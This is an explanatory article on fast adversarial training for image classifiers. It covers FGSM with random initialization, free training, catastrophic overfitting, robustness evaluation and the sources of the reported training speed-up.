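# Fast adversarial training with FGSM and random initialization

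## Why was adversarial training slow, and why was the one-step version abandoned?

Fast adversarial training is a group of methods that make image classifiers resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their input, using about as much computation as ordinary training. The best-known version dates from January 2020 and uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that most researchers had given up on for training. In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that training with FGSM worked if the attack started from a random point near the image instead of from the image itself.

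Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's loss. It predates the fast version, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes it as still the most reliable known defence. The standard multi-step form is still slow, taking about ten times the computation of ordinary training.

### The objective

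An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that changing each pixel's value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record could change the output of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time.

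Researchers usually fix in advance how much the attacker may change. The perturbation ball of radius ε is the set of all changes that move each pixel value by at most ε. (Geometrically it is a cube. The word "ball" comes from the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single coordinate.) On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Real attackers need not stay inside the ball, but it turns a vague worry into a problem one can write down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it like this:

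$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. The pair (x, y) is drawn from the data distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over D. The perturbation is δ, and the condition under the "max" keeps it inside the ball. L is the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the image in the ball with the highest loss, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep even that loss low.

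The formula is appealing because it covers every attack inside the ball, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but the inner maximum is hard to compute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so in practice every method approximates it. The methods differ mainly in how accurate the approximation is and how much computation it takes.

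Once an attack has produced a perturbation, the network trains on the altered image as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

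### One step or many

FGSM comes from pretending that the loss is linear inside the ball. Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. If the loss really is linear, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each pixel now contributes separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the ball allows, so the best choice is

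$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. No other point in the ball does better. Under linearity, then, FGSM gives the exact worst case for a single gradient computation. The sum also shows why tiny changes do so much damage: an image has thousands of pixel values, and every one of them pushes in the harmful direction at once.

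FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25 of the pixel range.

Deep networks are curved, so the slope at the original image can mislead about what happens further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps and measuring the slope again after each:

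$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size α is how far each pixel moves in one step, and clipping returns any pixel that has moved past ε to the edge of the ball. The attack can start from a zero perturbation or a random one. PGD-7 is the attack with seven steps.

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to the loss, then a backward pass through the layers. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per batch of images, to update the weights. FGSM training needs a second to compute the perturbation. N-step PGD training needs N + 1, so PGD-7 needs eight. Little else in the procedure takes much time. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 took about seven times as long as ordinary training,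 and that two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors to train adversarially on ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection.

So the obvious economy was to drop from eight passes to two. Researchers had in fact started there.

### From FGSM training to PGD training

Before FGSM, generating an adversarial example meant running a slow constrained optimisation for every image, which made training on such examples impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimisation with the one-step formula and trained on an equally weighted mix of the losses on clean and FGSM images. Without this training, their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. A larger network of the same kind trained this way misclassified 17.9%, and clean accuracy also improved slightly. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as those networks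 still misclassified between 86% and 90% of FGSM images.

The 2014 experiments lacked a stronger test. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) supplied one on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained a network with a close relative of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Against that same one-step attack, the network's accuracy stayed around 74% at every radius from 2/255 to 16/255, compared with roughly 30% for an ordinarily trained network. But the training gave little protection against the iterative version of the attack, which reduced accuracy to 29.1% at the smallest radius and 1.5% at the largest, compared with 23.3% and 0.7% for the ordinary network.

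When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM itself, accuracy was higher on the attacked images than on clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its direction, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They also tried training on iterative examples, found no benefit, and guessed that much larger models might be necessary.

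*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained what was going wrong, and I think its explanation is still the right place to start.

The one-step training loss has two different minima. In the first, the ball around the image contains no harmful points, so the network is robust. In the second, harmful points exist, but the gradient at the original image no longer leads to them. The training loss is just as low, but the network has weakened the attack without becoming robust. This is called gradient masking, meaning that the gradient is no longer a good guide to the damage an attacker can do.

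Their measurements on Kurakin's network fit the second case. The one-step attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack produced on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient was larger on average in the adversarially trained network, but it pointed the wrong way because the loss surface had become sharply curved close to each image.

If the bad gradient is a local artefact, a small random move should escape it. This is the idea of R+FGSM, which first shifts every pixel by a fixed amount α in a random direction and then spends what remains of the budget on a gradient step:

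$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big),$$

where z is random Gaussian noise and α is smaller than ε. With α set to half of ε, the random move (here in front of the least-likely-class step) raised the error of Kurakin's network from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two proper gradient steps reached only 58.3%. For this network, a random direction was a better first move than its own gradient.

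Tramèr and colleagues also tried the random step in training. Their MNIST network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. A randomised one-step defence had thus failed by 2017, though its random start and step size differed from those that Wong and colleagues later used. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained on perturbations computed from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model in training cannot distort. This helped against attacks transferred from other networks but left the model vulnerable to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

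Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD, which takes more computation than a one-step attack. To support this choice, they studied the inner maximum by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests but does not prove that an attacker who uses gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps of 2/255 at radius 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. They also found that small networks could collapse under PGD training and predict a single class for every image, which lends some support to Kurakin's guess about network size.

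"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that networks trained with FGSM at large ε overfitted to the FGSM images and showed no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce nearly the same adversarial example, so FGSM is a reasonable adversary to train against.

### Free adversarial training

After 2017 the choice was between a cheap method that failed and a costly one that worked. Shafahi and colleagues looked for savings in the backward pass itself. PGD training computes gradients for the pixels, throws away everything else, and then makes a fresh pass for the weights. But a single backward pass can deliver both. Free adversarial training uses it as follows:

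1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ, which starts at zero at the beginning of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights. Move δ by a full ε in the direction of the sign of the pixel gradient, and clip it back into the ball.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m rounds, then go to the next batch and carry δ over.

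The method trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs (full runs through the training data) by m, so the total number of passes equals that of ordinary training. This repetition hurts clean accuracy when m is large. With m = 8 on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues reported 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for a network trained with PGD-7. With m = 2, accuracy under a 20-step attack was much lower, at about 34%.

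The free method's success is puzzling because each of its attack steps is a full-size FGSM step, the kind that had failed in training before. Wong and colleagues noted that, unlike earlier FGSM training, the free method rarely starts from the clean image, because it inherits δ from the previous round or batch. A perturbation computed for other images has no obvious value for new ones, so they suspected that any non-zero start would work.

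### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also named the way FGSM training fails "catastrophic overfitting". The model's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to near zero, while it still resists the one-step attack used in training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from the clean image at ε = 8/255. For about twenty epochs the training worked, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy on the test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have thought that robustness had doubled.

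In the same epoch, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two went from almost parallel to almost perpendicular. The linear approximation behind FGSM no longer held, which is the second minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described. The new finding is that one-step training can work for a long while and then fail abruptly, so a researcher who tested only the finished network would have concluded that it had never worked.

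Pan repeated FGSM training with checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the main drop in robustness took about 75 batches, a fraction of an epoch. *SORA* (2026), a paper on a newer fast training method, points out that this failure is mostly but not exclusively a one-step problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already seen it in two-step PGD and in free training at larger radii. It differs from robust overfitting, a slow decline in test robustness late in training that also affects multi-step methods.

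### Why the test attack must be stronger

A weak attack may be good enough for training if it keeps moving the weights in a useful direction, but it is a bad measure of robustness in testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The true worst-case accuracy can only be lower, since another attack may succeed where this one failed. Mądry's network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Gradient masking makes the gap between weak and strong attacks far wider. After the collapse in Pan's run, the network still had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, although a ten-step attack broke it.

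Wong and colleagues tested with PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps of size 2/255 from each of 10 random starting points. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after all ten runs. The extra steps let the attack follow a curved loss surface, and the restarts help when one starting point is in a region where the attack works poorly.

PGD has blind spots of its own, however many steps it takes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two, the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to exactly zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

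- a version of PGD that halves its step when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the network scales up all its class scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

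The three CIFAR-10 defences relevant here lost a moderate amount of robust accuracy. Mądry's PGD-trained network dropped from a previously reported 47.04% to 44.04%, Wong's from 46.06% to 43.21%, and Shafahi's from 46.19% to 41.47%. The networks differ in architecture, so their ranking means little. The results of individual attacks are more informative about gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left Wong's network at 53.32% on its own, well above the 43.22% under the best gradient attack, so gradients were still more useful for finding its weaknesses. The reverse was true of one of the broken defences in the same comparison, which kept 32.34% under the best gradient attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack.

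## What does the method do in each training step?

Wong and colleagues' method, FGSM-RS (RS stands for random start), is nearly the same as plain FGSM training. The main difference is that it moves every pixel by a random amount before measuring the gradient, whereas plain FGSM measures the gradient at the original image. The step size α is also adjustable, while plain FGSM always moves each pixel by the full radius ε.

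### The training loop

For each batch of images, FGSM-RS training goes through five steps:

1. Draw a random offset for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network on the shifted images, compute the loss against the correct labels, and use a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip each pixel's total displacement from the original image to the range from −ε to ε.
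5. Run the network on the resulting images and update the weights to reduce the loss there.

The first four steps fit into one formula, with η for the random offsets and Π for the clipping:

$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

This is PGD with a random start and a single, unusually large step. Other papers call it RS-FGSM, and *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks, lists it as FFGSM.

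The loop discards the perturbation after each batch and draws new offsets for the next one, so over 30 epochs the attack on each image starts from 30 different points. The weight update uses only the attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The update also treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights through the gradient in step 2.

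FGSM-RS needs two backward passes per batch, the same as plain FGSM. Generating the random noise adds almost no time. In Wong's CIFAR-10 experiments, a run took between 12.2 and 12.4 minutes whether the attack started from zero, from noise or from an earlier perturbation.

Step 4 clips the total displacement from the original image, so the ε limit applies to the random offset and the gradient step combined. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues objected to this because clipping can remove a good part of the gradient step, leaving a perturbation more like plain noise.

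Practical implementations usually need one more clip, which the published algorithm leaves out, to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. With this clip, a pixel at 250 can rise by only 5, even if ε is 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe FGSM with a final projection that returns the altered image to the valid range, and Tramèr and colleagues clip their adversarial images in the same way.

On ordinary photographs, this mostly affects the very dark and very bright areas. On MNIST it affects nearly everything, because more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or exactly white, by Tramèr's count. A black pixel can only get brighter, so if the gradient step is in the darker direction and is at least as large as ε, the pixel ends up black again.

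### What happens to one pixel

In this example, ε = 8 and α = 10, both in 255ths of the pixel range, and one pixel has brightness 120. The loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, so the loss gradient at this pixel is positive.

If the random offset is +5, the pixel starts at 125. The gradient step takes it to 135, which is 15 above the original, and clipping returns it to 128. If the offset is −6, the pixel starts at 114 and the step takes it to 124. This is only 4 above the original and inside the ball, so clipping doesn't change it. Plain FGSM would have put the pixel at 128 in both cases.

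The share of pixels that end on the edge of the ball is easy to work out. Let u be the random offset measured in the direction of the attack, so that a positive u means the draw has already moved the pixel the harmful way. Like the offset itself, u is uniform between −ε and ε. The pixel reaches the edge if u + α is at least ε, that is, if u lies in the top stretch of the interval, from ε − α to ε. This stretch has length α and the whole interval has length 2ε, so

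$$\text{share on the edge} = \frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With α = 10 and ε = 8, about 1,920 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), or 62.5%, end exactly 8 away from the original. The rest are spread evenly between +2 and +8 in the attack direction. Even a value that starts at −8 reaches +2, so none ends up shifted against the attack direction.

The average move takes one more line. The offsets average to zero, so without clipping the average displacement in the attack direction would be α. Clipping removes the overshoot. A pixel that overshoots does so by anything between 0 and α, with every amount equally likely, so by α/2 on average. Since a share α/(2ε) of the pixels overshoot,

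$$\text{average move} = \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon} = \alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

At α = 10, this gives 10 − 3.125, or about 6.9. Clipping therefore removes nearly a third of the gradient step, which is the effect de Jorge and colleagues were referring to.

Both formulas hold for α up to 2ε and leave out the clipping to valid pixel values. They also assume that the sign of a pixel's gradient does not depend on that pixel's own offset. This is true when the loss is linear inside the ball and roughly true when it is close to linear.

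On a linear loss, the random start makes the attack weaker. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by 8 in the direction that raises the loss, which is the most any attack in the ball can do. FGSM-RS moves pixels by 6.9 on average in that direction, which gives about 86% of the possible rise in loss. Any benefit of the random start to training must therefore come from something other than a better solution to the linear problem.

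The formulas also show the reason for using a step larger than the radius, which *Torchattacks* credits Wong and colleagues with doing first. With α = ε, only half the pixels reach the edge and the average move is 6. Wong and colleagues worried that such an attack might be too weak, so they raised α to 1.25ε. At α = 2ε, every pixel ends on the edge wherever it started, so the random offset affects only where the attack measures the gradient, and training at that setting failed.

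### From free training to a random start

The idea of random initialization came from free adversarial training, which carries the perturbation from one batch over to the next. Wong and colleagues suspected that the inherited perturbation helps only because it is not zero, in which case random noise should work just as well.

The tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The step size was also 8/255, so that only the starting point differed from plain FGSM. Each network trained for 30 epochs in batches of 128 images, and the results are averages over three runs. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts (PGD-50-10).

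| Starting perturbation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniformly random | 85.32% | 44.01% |

As guessed, the inherited perturbation did not need to contain anything useful, since noise did at least as well. The 1.6-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful over three runs. Clean accuracy is nearly the same in all three rows, so testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed that the first network was defenceless against attack.

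The jump from 0% to 44% makes the random start look more powerful than it is. Plain FGSM training works reasonably well until it collapses, and the network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed still had about 40% accuracy under PGD just before it collapsed. By this comparison, the random start adds at most a few points of robustness, and in this experiment it mainly helped by preventing a collapse during the 30 epochs.

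It is also less certain that the experiment explains free training itself. Free training repeats each batch several times, and from the second pass on, the inherited perturbation was computed for the same images. The repeated steps closely resemble a multi-step attack on a network that changes slightly between steps. Wong's comparison removed the repetition, so it showed that a non-zero start can be enough in FGSM training. It did not show whether free training succeeds because of its non-zero start or its repeated steps.

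### Why the earlier random start had failed

Wong and colleagues also had to explain why their random start should work better in training than R+FGSM, the randomised attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried without success in 2017.

The two attacks look similar but change each pixel quite differently. R+FGSM uses only the sign of its random draw. With the usual setting at ε = 8, each pixel starts at +4 or −4 from its original value and then moves 4 in the direction of the gradient. It ends either 8 away from the original value or back at that value, each about half the time. FGSM-RS can start a pixel anywhere between −8 and +8 and then takes a larger step, so the pixel can end at a wide range of values.

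(The notation in the papers invites confusion here. Tramèr and colleagues use α for the size of the random move and ε − α for the gradient step, while later papers use α for the gradient step. At the usual setting both are ε/2, so nothing changes. Wong's appendix also prints the R+FGSM start without the sign function, as ε/2 times a normal random number, although the accompanying words place it on the surface of a hypercube, as in the original.)

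To find out which difference mattered, Wong and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with every combination of the two starts and the two step sizes, using ten random seeds for each. The radius was 0.3 of the pixel range. The fourth column of the table below gives the average displacement in the attack direction after clipping to the ball, calculated as in the pixel example and ignoring the limits at black and white.

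| Start of each pixel | Gradient step | Where a pixel can end | Average move | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 or −0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 0 or 0.30 | 0.150 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| +0.15 or −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 or 0.30 | 0.225 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform from −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 0.131 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform from −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.225 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

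The uniform start alone made the largest difference, adding 38 points. The full step alone did not help. Average accuracy fell by eight points, but the runs varied so much that a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Combined with the uniform start, the full step added another 13 points and made the results much steadier.

The ten R+FGSM runs had an average accuracy of 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Since accuracy cannot go below zero, some runs must have ended with almost no robustness and others with a good deal. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues had reported for R+FGSM training came from a single network and is well within that spread. A luckier seed in 2017 might have given one-step training a better reputation, though anyone who repeated the experiment would soon have noticed how unreliable it was.

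The fourth column rules out small steps as the explanation for R+FGSM's failure. The methods in the second and fourth rows push pixels equally far on average, but their robust accuracies are 60 points apart. With the smaller step, the uniform start pushes pixels slightly less than R+FGSM does and still gives the better network. On MNIST, at least, something about the spread of the starting points matters beyond the average strength of the attack.

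Wong and colleagues attributed the failure to the small number of final positions a pixel could take. They argued that a network trained only on pixels moved by 0 or ±ε may become robust only at those values. The notes to their published code, *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2019), accordingly list a random start that covers only part of the ball among the known causes of training failure.

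The paper's CIFAR-10 results fit this account poorly. One network started each step from the previous batch's perturbation. If the first perturbation is zero, as in free training, and each step has size ε, then each pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. From zero it moves to one edge, and from an edge it either stays, because of the clipping, or returns to zero. The only exceptions are pixels close to black or white, where the valid range cuts the move short. R+FGSM produces the same three values, yet this network reached 42.37% robust accuracy. The datasets and radii differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that covering the whole ball is unnecessary on CIFAR-10.

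Tramèr and colleagues had found a sign that randomness during training could help. One of their MNIST networks used input dropout, which blanks out a random fifth of the pixels each time the network sees a training image. After FGSM training, this network misclassified 11.6% of FGSM images and 11.1% of R+FGSM images, so an attacker gained nothing from the extra random move. Without input dropout, the same network misclassified 4.3% of FGSM images and 40.6% of R+FGSM images, a gap that usually indicates a misleading gradient close to the original image. Tramèr and colleagues likened input dropout to training with a randomised one-step attack. They did not pursue it because it helped only marginally in their other networks and earlier work had found that it hurt accuracy on ImageNet.

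## Where did the speed come from?

An epoch of FGSM-RS should take about a quarter as long as an epoch of PGD-7, because it needs two backward passes per batch instead of eight. Wong and colleagues reported a far larger speedup. On CIFAR-10, they reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while Mądry's published PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, nearly 800 times as long. Most of that gap comes from techniques for training ordinary classifiers quickly, which they borrowed from the DAWNBench contest.

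From November 2017 to April 2018, Stanford researchers ran DAWNBench, a competition to reach a fixed accuracy on held-out images in the least time. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) explains that time per epoch is a poor measure by itself, because many tricks that shorten an epoch also hurt the final accuracy.

The small research lab fast.ai won the CIFAR-10 training categories. When it entered, the leading system needed just over an hour to reach 94% accuracy on clean images. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, reports that a variant of ResNet-18 did so in 10 minutes, and that a student working separately cut the time to 6 minutes on one graphics card. Wong and colleagues used the same variant for their CIFAR-10 experiments. Their adversarial training times are therefore in the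 same range as fast ordinary training, although the hardware and targets differ.

### The cyclic learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The usual piecewise schedule starts it at about 0.1 and divides it by ten whenever test accuracy stops improving, two or three times in all. Training with this schedule often takes hundreds of epochs.

A cyclic schedule fixes the length of the run in advance. For a run of N epochs, Wong and colleagues raised the rate linearly from zero to a maximum λ over the first half and lowered it linearly back to zero over the second half. After t epochs it is

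$$\text{rate}(t) = \lambda\left(1 - \left|\frac{2t}{N} - 1\right|\right).$$

With N = 15 and λ = 0.2, the rate peaks midway through the eighth epoch and averages 0.1 over the whole run.

Because the shape depends on N, stopping a 30-epoch run halfway is not equivalent to doing a 15-epoch run. To find the shortest run that was good enough, Wong and colleagues therefore had to train new networks for every length they tried, three for each. The 6.3 minutes is the time for one run of that length and excludes the search.

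Smith and Topin (2017), in *Super-Convergence*, had shown that one large learning-rate cycle can save training time. Their 56-layer network reached 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 weight updates, while the piecewise schedule peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000. They argued that a large learning rate itself limits overfitting, so anyone using one should weaken other measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.

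Smith and Topin found the maximum learning rate with a trial run in which the rate climbs slowly from near zero. Test accuracy rises at first and falls once the updates become too large, and the rate at the peak is the highest worth using. For some networks, accuracy stayed high even at a rate of 3, though most of these experiments used batches of 1,000 images, which allow higher rates than Wong's batches of 128.

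Wong and colleagues used the largest learning rate at which the training loss did not diverge, which was 0.2 for both FGSM-RS and PGD-7 but only 0.04 for free adversarial training. They don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that free training updates the weights eight times in a row on the same images, so even a modest learning rate moves the weights a long way before the next batch.

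### Mixed precision

Training software normally stores each number in 32 bits (single precision). Numbers in 16 bits (half precision) take half the memory, and recent graphics cards have circuits, called tensor cores, that multiply them faster. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) reports that the arithmetic itself is two to eight times faster in half precision.

The drawback is that the standard 16-bit format loses small numbers. Any value below 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, becomes zero. An update can also be lost if it is more than about 2,000 times smaller than the weight, because the sum rounds back to the old weight.

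Mixed-precision training stores the weights, gradients and layer outputs in 16 bits and keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. Updates go to the master copy, and the software rounds it to 16 bits for the next forward and backward pass. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech model without the master copy, the model's accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms. They also added up the products inside each layer in 32 bits, because some networks lost accuracy otherwise.

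Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor, then divides the weight gradients by that constant before the update. An object detector failed to train in 16 bits without scaling but worked normally with a factor of only 8. Narang's ImageNet classifiers needed no scaling, and a ResNet-50 reached 76.0% accuracy in mixed precision and 75.9% in single precision.

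Current software usually adjusts the loss-scaling factor during training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes raising the factor while training steps succeed and lowering it when a gradient overflows. The newer bfloat16 format has the same range as 32-bit numbers and needs no loss scaling.

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues used the O1 setting of Apex, a library from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA, O1 runs matrix multiplications in 16 bits, keeps operations that need more precision in 32 bits and adjusts the loss scaling automatically. For CIFAR-10 they used O2, which, as NVIDIA's *Advanced Amp Usage* explains, converts most of the weights to 16 bits and keeps 32-bit master copies. They turned loss scaling off for CIFAR-10 because training worked without it and ran slightly faster. NVIDIA has since deprecated this part of Apex in favour of the equivalent built into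 PyTorch, the software framework that Wong's code uses.

### Testing in half precision

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so loss scaling does not change the direction of the attack. Rounding a gradient to zero does change it, because zero has no sign and the attack leaves that pixel where it is.

Half precision makes the attack somewhat weaker during training. When testing, it can make the network look more robust than it is, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but always tested in single precision.

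Testing in large batches can make the problem worse. Standard code averages the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. In a batch of 128 images, a pixel gradient of 2⁻²⁰ would shrink to 2⁻²⁷, which rounds to zero in 16-bit precision. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes weaker attacks to this averaging and includes 16-bit attacks in its experiments to test the link with vanishing gradients.

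Half-precision testing does not seem to explain Wong's result on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 45.6% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS in single precision, close to Wong's 46.1%, although they used early stopping and tested on only 1,000 images.

### Dividing up the CIFAR-10 speed-up

The table below compares the training times that Wong and colleagues measured. A "sweep" is one forward and one backward pass over the training set. An epoch contains eight sweeps for PGD-7, two for FGSM-RS and one for free training. The sweep figures follow from the published epoch counts and training times.

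| Method | Epochs | Sweeps | Seconds per epoch | Seconds per sweep | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, Mądry's code | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456.2 | 182 | 4,966 |
| Free training, Shafahi's code | 205 | 205 | 197.8 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast techniques | 10 | 80 | 104.9 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| Free training, fast techniques | 80 | 80 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, fast techniques | 15 | 30 | 25.4 | 12.7 | 6.3 |

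The measured ratio of time per epoch is 104.9 to 25.4, or 4.1, close to the predicted 4. With the fast techniques, a sweep takes about 13 seconds for every method, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of sweeps. PGD-7 and free training both need 80 sweeps and finish within seconds of each other.

FGSM-RS needs 15 epochs to reach 45%, while PGD-7 needs 10, which reduces the speedup from 4.1 times to 2.8. FGSM-RS probably needs more epochs because 45% is close to the best it can do in this setting, but easy for PGD-7 to reach. In longer runs, FGSM-RS ended at about 46% and PGD-7 at about 51%. The stronger attack gives the network more to learn from in each epoch, so the network passes 45% sooner. The speedup of 2.8 therefore applies only to the 45% target, and FGSM-RS might never have reached a target of 50%.

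The one-step attack thus accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and everything else for a factor of about 280:

$$\frac{4966}{6.34} \approx 783 \approx \underbrace{20.5}_{\text{fewer epochs}} \times \underbrace{13.9}_{\text{cheaper epochs}} \times \underbrace{2.8}_{\text{one-step attack}}$$

The first two factors compare PGD-7 without and with the fast techniques. They should not be credited entirely to the learning rate and mixed precision, because the 4,966-minute run also used a different network and codebase.

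The factor of 20.5 is the drop from 205 epochs to 10. Much of it is probably due to the cyclic schedule, but the comparison is uneven because Wong and colleagues searched for the shortest run that would reach 45%, while 205 epochs was just the length of the older run. A similar search with the old schedule might have shortened that run too.

The factor of 13.9 combines the effects of mixed precision, a smaller network and different code. Mądry's network was a Wide ResNet, which is much larger than ResNet-18. Wong and colleagues published no single-precision times for CIFAR-10, so the split is uncertain, but on ImageNet mixed precision made training only 1.2 to 1.35 times as fast. If the gain on CIFAR-10 was similar, the smaller network and the new code made each epoch about ten times as fast. Even if mixed precision had given the full eightfold gain in arithmetic, they would still account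 for a factor of 1.7.

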